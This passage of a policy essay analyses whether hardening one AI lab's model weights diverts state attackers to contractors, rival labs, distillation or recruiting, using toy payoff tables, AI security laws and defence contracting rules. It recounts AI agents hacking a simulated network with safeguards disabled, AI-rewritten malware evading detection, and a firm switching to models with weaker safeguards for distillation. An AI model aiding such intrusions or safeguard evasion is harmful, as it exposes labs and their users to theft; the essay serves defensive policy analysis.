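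RAND's scale is also limited to the security of model weights. A contractor with an account on an unreleased model, or a supplier that knows how a lab trains its models, does not lower the lab's level, because neither has a path to the weights. A lab could therefore reach SL5 while a state could still steal access or know-how from its partners. Whether a blocked attacker would turn to those partners depends on whether it would accept less than the weights.

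### What a blocked attacker might settle for

A state that wants to use a model for a few weeks, perhaps to look for flaws in another country's software, might do nearly as well with a stolen account as with the model's weights. The contractors used Claude Mythos Preview for about that long. Contractors, testers and ordinary customers are obvious targets for a state seeking such access. We should expect displacement to them to be fairly common, by analogy with the thieves who turned to similar cars without LoJack.

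Account access is a worse substitute for stolen weights when a state wants to run the model on a large scale for years. The developer can see how people use its accounts, refuse some requests and close an account at any moment. Storm-0558 lost access to the State Department's email in this way when Microsoft invalidated the key the group was using. A developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy of the weights, so a state with this aim would keep looking for one at the lab, a cloud host or a customer's site, and might wait years for an opening.

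A state that mainly wants to build its own models may need only know-how. Hardening the lab's model weights would do little to protect that know-how, which has many possible sources, including the lab's current and former employees. An agency that had been seeking both might assign more of its people to acquiring know-how.

Attackers could also shift towards stealing model weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's capabilities, for example through stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation. If contractors' accounts become harder to misuse than the weights are to steal, a state that had been content to use a model through those accounts may decide to steal the weights instead.

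## Would securing one AI lab send state attackers to less secure developers?

If a state could attack only one AI lab at a time, securing that lab would probably lead the state to attack a less secure developer instead. A state with enough hackers would already be attacking both, so securing one would not send it to the other. Nobody has measured either response among AI labs. In the closest case to direct evidence, a Chinese company gave up on one American model and turned to others with weaker safeguards, but it was copying the models' answers rather than stealing their weights.

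### One thief and three labs

In an invented example, labs A, B and C hold models worth 100, 70 and 40 to a thief. The thief's expected net gain from attacking a lab is the value of its model times the chance of success, minus the cost of the attack.

| Lab | Value of the model | Chance of success | Cost of the attack | Net gain | Net gain after A improves its security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
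| A | 100 | 50% | 20 | 30 | −20 |
| B | 70 | 50% | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 60% | 10 | 14 | 14 |

A thief who can attack only one lab picks A. Lab A then improves its security, which cuts the thief's chance of success to 20% and doubles the cost of an attack to 40. Attacking A would now lose him 20 on average, so he attacks B. The number of attacks stays the same, but the total expected loss falls from 50 (half of 100) to 35 (half of 70). Lab B is worse off, because its expected loss rises from zero to 35.

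Now suppose the thief is a state with enough hackers to attack all three labs. Each attack is worth making by itself, so the state was already attacking B and C. When it abandons A, B and C face the same risk as before, and the total expected loss falls from 109 to 59.

This result depends on a second stolen model being worth as much as it would be alone. A state that only wants the best copy it can get has less use for B's model if it already has A's. With the figures in the table, such a state does best by attacking A and B and leaving C alone. C's model would help only if both other attacks failed, so attacking C as well would bring in 6 on average and cost 10. Once A is too hard to attack, C's model helps whenever the attack on B fails, and attacking C brings in 12 on average for the same cost. Displacement can therefore occur without any shortage of hackers, and in this case the new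 target is C, the weakest developer.

The benefit of securing A also depends on how good the other models are. If B's model were worth 88, a thief limited to one attack would still prefer A, by 30 to 29, but securing A would cut the expected loss only from 50 to 44. Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main type of AI model. With a gap that small, a rival's model is a close substitute for many purposes.

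### How many labs can a state attack at once?

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from RAND's earlier work, on which the most capable states can run more than 100 standard hacking operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If ten developers had models worth stealing, such a state could run a standard operation against each of them every year and still have more than 90 left for foreign ministries, arms makers and other targets.

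The leading labs are not yet secure against a standard state operation, so a state like this has little reason to choose between them. That changes when one lab becomes secure enough to require a top-priority operation, because the state can run only a few of those. It then has to decide whether that lab's model deserves one. If not, it can move the team to the next lab, but it is probably already attacking that lab, so the extra people would help, though probably less than if nobody had been attacking it before.

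Smaller states are more like the thief who can attack only one lab. A government with a single good hacking unit has to choose a target, and we should expect it to choose another when the first becomes too hard to attack. Even a large state may have few people who understand the systems that train and run AI models, so the figure of 100 operations could overstate how many labs it can attack well.

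AI agents may be removing this scarcity. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A standard state operation can cost $10 million, which would pay for 20,000 attempts even at ten times the computing cost of that run.

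A real lab would be harder to break into than the simulated network, which nobody was defending while the models attacked it. At a real lab, a clumsy attempt can alert the security team and spoil later ones. An error in the setup also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which a state using an ordinary account would have to get around.

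State hackers are already using AI to save labour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, which fits public reports about Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds attack. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. In the SolarWinds operation, a person had controlled each intrusion by hand.

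Breaking into the best-protected systems still seems to take skilled people. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges Irregular rates as hard and none of those it rates as elite. If this pattern lasts, a state could use AI agents against developers with ordinary security and keep its best hackers for the leading lab. Securing the leading lab would then make little difference to the other developers, because the agents would be attacking them anyway.

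### Copying a model through its answers

A state may not need anyone's weights if its companies can copy much of what a model does through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, often through fake accounts.

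In a joint warning in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, America's National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it, but they do not allege that the government directed it. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

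Anthropic has published its own figures for 2026. They cover different lengths of time, so a daily average makes them easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
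| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that both companies were active throughout the three months. Fox News reported that in February Anthropic had attributed 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies. The later figures total about 190 million exchanges. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in getting governments to act against its competitors.

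Anthropic also describes a clear case of target displacement. Zhipu was trying to copy the hacking abilities of American models, including Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, and Anthropic saw that they chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Almost none of the state hacking cases include evidence of the attacker's reasons.

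Switching was relatively easy for Zhipu. It needed working accounts with the other developer, whereas someone stealing weights would have to break into a new network and find the files. Zhipu is also a company rather than a state hacking unit. The case shows that a safeguard at one developer can send a copier to another, but it is much weaker evidence of how often thieves of weights would move. It is also unclear how much Zhipu lost by switching. Opus 4.6 was weaker than Fable, but Zhipu used it mainly to grade the answers of the other developer's model, which may have been nearly as good as Fable.

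Other companies kept the same target but changed how they reached it. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some companies have automated this switch, so their requests take another path as soon as a developer blocks one.

People disagree about how well distillation replaces stolen weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that it lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A copy can score well on popular tests but do worse at other work. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation. He noted that DeepSeek's R1 performed worse than OpenAI's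 best models on various tests, even if DeepSeek had partly distilled it from one of them. Anthropic says its own experiments produced substantial gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

Distillation also requires access to the model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. If developers keep more of their best models to themselves, distillation will become a poorer substitute for theft, at least for a state that wants the most capable model.

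### Know-how, staff and free models

A state with its own AI industry may want know-how more than a finished model. Stolen weights are useful at once but are soon overtaken by newer models, while a better training method can improve every model the state builds afterwards. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some "algorithmic insights", their term for the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, more strategically valuable than any single model.

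They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have made any language model they trained much more useful. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to exploit an insight like this, but one who lacks them could still sell it to somebody better equipped.

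Stealing a developer's methods could save a state a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computing power as an up-to-date rival to get the same result. Stealing a year's worth of improvements would be especially valuable to a state with good engineers but too few advanced chips.

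Insights are also harder to guard than weights, because researchers need them in their code, documents and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. Six are new since RAND's earlier list for weights, including reading someone's screen over their shoulder and drawing secrets out of employees in conversation. The 20 experts they consulted judged some methods, such as exploiting badly configured systems or learning from former employees, to be feasible even for amateurs. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of actual thefts.

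A lab might reasonably choose to protect its weights against standard state operations but its insights only against opportunistic hackers, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. An attacker who failed to get the weights would then find the insights much easier to steal. The attacker might also be able to get the same insights elsewhere. Only Lab A and its partners hold Lab A's weights, but Lab B may have discovered the same training method independently or hired someone who knew it.

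Hiring is often a legal way to acquire a lab's insights. Brundage points out that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. A company with close ties to a foreign government can offer a lab's engineer a better salary, and stronger network security does not prevent this. A state can also try to place an agent in a lab. Strict divisions between research teams would limit what that agent could learn, so the state might prefer a developer where most employees can read most documents.

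Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, reduce the value of a theft because a stolen model is worth only as much as it adds to what the thief can get for free. In the three-lab example, suppose a free model is worth 45. A's model then adds 55, B's adds 25 and C's adds nothing. Attacking A would still bring an average net gain of 7.5, but attacking B would bring an average loss of 2.5. If A improves its security, the thief uses the free model and steals nothing. Similarly, as the models built by a state's own companies improve, fewer foreign developers are worth attacking as a second choice.

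### Would they have done it anyway?

Distillation, hiring and the theft of insights count as displacement only if someone uses them more because weights have become harder to steal. There is no sign of this so far. The distillation campaigns began by late 2024, and the leading labs' weights are still vulnerable to a capable state, so better protection of the weights can hardly have caused them. Distillation is also cheap. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies doing it buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers. A company that can get useful training data this way has good reason to do so whether or not a government agency is trying to steal the weights.

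Stronger protection of the weights could still increase the use of these methods, for example if a blocked agency moved some of its officers to recruiting the lab's engineers. The size of the increase depends on how much the agency and its country's companies already use them. A company that already collects as many answers as it can use for training gains nothing from help collecting more. The less these methods can expand, the more likely it is that blocking the theft of weights simply reduces the total.

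A researcher could test this if one lab secured its weights on a known date and its competitors did not. If attackers were displaced, distillation, recruitment or attempted theft aimed at the competitors should then increase by more than the general trend. Developers can already count many distillation attempts, as Anthropic has done. But they seldom announce exactly when their security improved, and a successful theft of weights might never become known.

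### Is a weaker stolen model a smaller loss?

Forcing a thief to settle for the second-best model can make an important difference. On the simulated network, the two newest OpenAI models succeeded every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, so a state that could steal only GPT-5.6 Sol would not have gained that ability. Even a delay of a few months could help defenders, who can use the stronger model in the meantime to find and fix flaws in their own software.

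This advantage disappears as less secure developers catch up. If Lab B is four months behind Lab A, in about four months B will have a model as good as A's is today, and the state can try to steal it. A's spending on security will have delayed the theft of such a model by about four months. This is the main reason to think one poorly secured developer near the frontier could undo the others' security work.

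The three-lab example doesn't show this problem because it measures harm by the model's value to the thief. Suppose instead that the harm we care about is the theft of a model that can break into well-defended networks, and that only models worth 60 or more, such as those at A and B, can do this. If only A improves its security, the thief attacks B instead, and his chance of getting a dangerous model stays at 50%. If B improves its security as well, he turns to C, whose model can't break into those networks.

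Securing A has still not made matters worse. The displacement would be malign only if theft from B did more damage than theft from A would have done. This could happen if B has poor monitoring and never discovers the theft, so nobody knows to prepare for what the thief might do with the model. It could also happen if the thief used B's model, without its safeguards, to attack A, which would make A's security less effective if the model could break into a lab like A. GPT-6 Astra's failure on every elite challenge suggests that models of its generation may not be good enough to break into the best-protected labs.

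Similar concerns apply to distillation. Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping copied capabilities out of China's military and intelligence systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that the copies lack necessary safeguards. A copy can be worse than the original and still be good enough for a particular military task. Which view of displacement is right therefore depends on the harm in question. Having to settle for a weaker model sets back a state that wants to lead in AI, but may not set back one that only needs a model to reach a certain level of ability.

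Brundage accepts that labs probably cannot protect most of their algorithmic secrets at a reasonable cost, because one person can pass a secret to another in a sentence or two. He still thinks weights are worth protecting. Algorithmic secrets matter because they help to make better weights or to use weights more effectively, so it ultimately matters who has the most capable weights. Weights are also large files, and almost no use of a model, even by a lab's own researchers, requires direct access to them. Brundage compares them to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which organisations use constantly and routinely protect. He thinks good design could make weights cost much more to steal than to recreate.

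A single lab could meet that goal without preventing the theft of a comparable model from another lab. A thief who finds A's model too hard to steal does not have to recreate it if B's is nearly as good and much easier to steal. The goal therefore has to apply to every developer whose model could replace A's. Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of security research so that the whole industry improves, which would help. Protecting A's weights alone might be enough for a while if A were years ahead, but when its rivals are only months behind, their security matters almost as much as A's.

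## What makes displacement smaller or less harmful?

Displacement should be smaller when defenders protect every comparable target and every route to it, and less harmful when the targets left exposed are worth much less to the attacker. Neither is likely to happen by itself, because each firm bases its security spending on its own losses. A common minimum standard, security terms in suppliers' contracts, stronger shared software and extra protection for the most valuable target could all help. Nobody has evaluated how any of these measures affects state attackers, so the case for each rests on how it should work and on evidence from other settings.

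### The losses a firm ignores

When a firm improves its security, it may divert attackers to other firms, much as the window bars in Shavell's example divert burglars to other houses. It may also protect other firms whose networks attackers would have entered through its own. The firm has no financial reason to consider either effect. It may therefore spend more on security than is best for firms as a group, because it ignores the attacks it diverts, or less, because it ignores the protection it gives others.

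*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models the second effect with airline baggage. An airline can search the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 began its journey in Malta and passed through Frankfurt.

In their example, each of two airlines would lose 1,000 in an explosion. An airline that doesn't search bags has a 20% chance of an explosion from its own baggage. If the other airline doesn't search either, there is also a 10% chance that a bomb will arrive from that airline. Searching costs 185 and removes only the first risk. The table gives one airline's expected cost.

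| | The other airline searches | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| It searches | 185 | 285 |
| It does not search | 200 | 280 |

If neither airline searches bags, the first to start would raise its own cost from 280 to 285, so neither starts. If both searched, each would pay only 185. An airline that could count on the other to search would do so too, because searching would then lower its own cost from 200 to 185. A believable promise might therefore be enough to get both to start.

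The incentive can be much weaker on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. Let p be the chance of a direct infection, q the chance of catching one from an unprotected neighbour, L the loss and k the number of unprotected neighbours. Protection is worth buying only if it costs less than

p × L × (1 − q)ᵏ

With the airline figures, an owner would pay up to 200 for protection if every neighbour had it, 180 if one neighbour lacked it, and about 77 if nine lacked it.

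The attackers in this model don't react to security, so it describes a lab connected to careless suppliers better than it describes rival labs. Kunreuther and Heal also consider burglars who do react. When some households advertise their alarms, the others face a higher risk and have more reason to buy one. Displacement can therefore push less secure targets to improve their security, if they notice the increased risk.

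In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian built on work by Jack Hirshleifer to analyse a "weakest link" case, in which everyone's safety depends on whoever makes the least effort. An example is a city wall that attackers can cross at its lowest point. Nobody gains by building higher than the lowest section, so the builder who gets the least benefit for the cost determines the height for everyone. If all the builders are alike, the best outcome they can reach separately is also the best for the group, but it can fall short when they differ, as a lab and its contractor do.

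Suppose a theft would cost a lab 900 and its contractor 100, and each step up in security costs each of them 15. The thief goes through whichever is less secure, so a step helps only if both take it.

| Steps both take | Chance of theft | Lab's expected cost | Contractor's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 | 30% | 285 | 45 | 330 |
| 2 | 20% | 210 | 50 | 260 |
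| 3 | 15% | 180 | 60 | 240 |

The contractor stops after one step, where its own cost is lowest. The lab would like to take three steps, but the second and third would be wasted unless the contractor took them too. Both spend too little, and together they lose 90 more than necessary.

### A common minimum

A rule that makes every firm invest solves the airlines' problem directly. A small fine can also solve it. In the example, a fine of slightly more than 5 makes searching cheaper than not searching, even for an airline acting alone, and each airline then saves 95.

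Making firms pay for the harm they cause others requires someone to establish where the harm began, which can be difficult. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bomb, and Microsoft never learned how Storm-0558 got its key. Varian adds that strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careless, generally fails in the weakest-link case, because a firm that expects full compensation has little reason to take care. He shows that a standard of due care can work better, because a firm pays only if it fell below the standard and every firm has the same level to aim for.

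A common minimum security standard mainly reduces target displacement, because it leaves a blocked attacker fewer developers with weak security to turn to. The closest precedent is West Germany's steering lock requirement, which covered old and new cars almost at once. American law does not yet require anything similar for model weights.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same duty. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

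Neither law sets a required level of security. A developer that kept a promise to stop ordinary criminals would meet its duty to protect its model weights, even if any capable state could steal them. It could also weaken its promise later, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones, so promising stronger security exposes a company to more legal risk.

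A California State Senate press release described the aim of SB 53 as "a level playing field". The law does give developers the same duty to publish, and publication may shame a careless developer into improving. But it could help a state attacker compare developers and pick the weakest, much as Mexican car thieves learned from advertising which models had LoJack. Both laws let developers redact details to protect their security, which limits this danger but makes it harder for outsiders to judge the developers' promises.

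The duty covers only developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates, and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A start-up can raise billions and train a powerful model before it sells anything, so it could hold weights worth stealing but fall outside the rule. California's legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require further legislation.

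Both laws can cover foreign developers, because neither defines a developer by nationality. The New York act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it covers a large foreign company that sells access there but not one that stays out of the state. American officials would struggle to inspect either company's data centres abroad. The act exempts academic research at New York's universities.

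Cloud hosts are a more serious gap. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only hosts other firms' models does not count as a frontier developer under the New York act. A developer's framework may include rules for its hosts, but the act places no duty on the host that holds a copy of the weights.

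Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Theft of model weights must be reported only if it results in death or injury. If a state stole a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft, so other developers might never learn that attackers had moved on to a new target.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, comes closer to a common minimum in name. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Because these standards are internal, the minimum may differ from company to company.

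The controls also mostly concern what models do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes checks on dangerous capabilities and on models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees oversee these checks. Mascellino describes no requirement for companies to protect their model weights from theft. A company could add this requirement to its own standards, and an auditor could then test whether the company meets it.

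The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud hosts, did not sign it, although they sent senior figures to the White House lunch where the signatories agreed to it, according to Stan's *'This is a start'* (2026). The text leaves room for a stricter version, saying that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

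The main objection to a common minimum, even a well-written one, is that a standard every covered developer had to meet within a year would probably have to be near SL3, which would not stop a capable state. A minimum at SL4 would stop far more attacks, but many developers could not comply without halting their work, and some might move to a country with weaker rules.

### Security terms in suppliers' contracts

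In the earlier example, the contractor would lose 15 by taking all three steps, while the lab would gain 105. The lab can therefore remedy tactical displacement through suppliers by paying the contractor to take the steps or making them a condition of the work.

Airlines have similar options. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could require its members to search bags and allow them to refuse bags from airlines that don't do so. A company can also treat everything from its partners as suspect. El Al, for example, was the only airline at the time that searched bags arriving from other airlines. Similarly, a lab that isolates its contractors' accounts from its main network does not have to rely on the contractors' own security.

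The US defence department has gone furthest with contract terms, through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. From the end of 2017, the department expected contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, but it largely relied on them to report their own compliance. Its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently. Under CMMC, many contractors need a certificate from an outside assessor to win work, and they must require the appropriate CMMC level from subcontractors that handle the same kind of information.

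The department announced the programme in 2019 and began writing it into contracts in November 2025. It planned to start mainly with self-assessment, add most outside certification a year later and reach full coverage only in November 2028. The top level, which is meant to protect against attackers such as state hackers, was among the last parts to start. The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company a little over $100,000 every three years. That excludes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors were already supposed to meet them.

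CMMC is too new for anyone to know whether certified suppliers lose fewer secrets. Comparing certified and uncertified companies would mislead, because those with good security can get certified first. A better test would use the phased schedule to compare similar suppliers that came under the rules at different dates, and check whether attacks rose among those still waiting. Researchers would need the Defense Department's records of thefts, including the ones it keeps secret.

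The programme also leaves out some important suppliers, because it does not apply to contracts that are only for off-the-shelf commercial products. RSA's login tokens and SolarWinds' monitoring software were both such products, so CMMC might not have covered either company.

For an AI lab, the biggest obstacle is its weak bargaining power. The defence department can refuse to do business with a parts maker that depends on it, but a lab short of computing power can hardly do the same with a cloud company. A data-labelling firm may be unable to vet tens of thousands of temporary workers closely at a price the lab would accept. Such costs can also drive small suppliers out of the market. The lab then depends on fewer partners, so it has fewer to guard, but each becomes a more attractive target.

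### Hardening what everyone uses

A fix to a widely used program protects every user who installs it, including those who haven't thought about security. If rival labs use the same program and install the fix, an attacker blocked at one lab cannot exploit the same flaw at another. This reduces target displacement and also closes some routes through suppliers.

Users of a free program have little reason to pay for securing it, because most of the benefit goes to others. A government or a large company can get around this incentive problem by paying once on everybody's behalf. An executive order of June 2026 has a similar aim. It calls on the federal government to work with companies to modernise and "harden" their information systems, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

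In April 2026, Anthropic began a large private effort called Project Glasswing. It judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The benefit reaches far beyond those organisations if they make software that others use, but if they mostly fix their private systems, the organisations left out become relatively easier targets.

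The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The ability to find flaws matters more to Glasswing, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after patching bugs in some of them. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries, while a proof covers every input within its stated limits, so an attacker gains nothing by searching harder for an exception. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to be very slow, and the proof for seL4, a small operating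 system kernel, took 20 person-years.

These proofs rule out particular kinds of flaw in particular pieces of code. Attackers can still look for flaws in the many libraries without proofs, or in whatever is next to the proven code, as they did with browsers. A proof about the original code would not have stopped the SolarWinds hackers, who put their own code into an update, and it would not stop an employee from selling a password.

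The long decline in browser zero-days is the best evidence that hardening shared software works, but it does not show that attackers steal less overall.

### Protecting the most valuable target first

The remaining remedy is to accept some displacement. As the three-lab example showed, protecting the lab with the most valuable model can reduce the total loss even if the thief then robs another lab.

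The main argument for securing the leading lab first is speed. CMMC's planned date for full coverage is nine years after its announcement, even though most of its requirements already existed. Suppose the leading lab could reach SL4 in one year, while a rule that every developer could meet would take three. If the lab waited for the rule, a state could steal the newest model at any time in those three years. Securing the lab first would limit the state to the second-best model for the last two, so it would get each new ability a few months later.

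Varian's model of a single attacker and defender suggests where such an effort is most likely to succeed. Each side weighs the cost of effort against what it stands to win or lose. If that cost is lower for the defender relative to the stakes, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter him. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make the maximum effort and still faces attacks. A lab might have the advantage in protecting its weights, but the attacker probably has it when the target is the lab's know-how, which is harder to guard.

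Securing the leading lab first is difficult because the lead can change. When labs are only months apart and strong security takes a year or more to build, another lab may have taken the lead by the time the first is secure. In that case, the state attacks the new leader and loses nothing. A delay of a few months also does little good if nobody uses it to prepare. The second lab would have a fair complaint if public money protected its biggest rival and left it to face more attacks.

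A government could avoid part of this problem by attaching the strictest duties to models instead of companies. For example, any developer whose model could break into well-defended networks would have to reach SL4 before it finished training the model, while developers of weaker models would face a lower standard. The top target would still have to be secured first, but if another developer took the lead, the strictest duties would apply to that developer. California and New York base their thresholds on computing power and revenue, which are easier to measure than dangerous abilities but only roughly indicate them.

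The protection would also have to cover every copy of the model, including those at cloud hosts. Otherwise the thief could steal an unprotected copy instead of settling for the second-best model.
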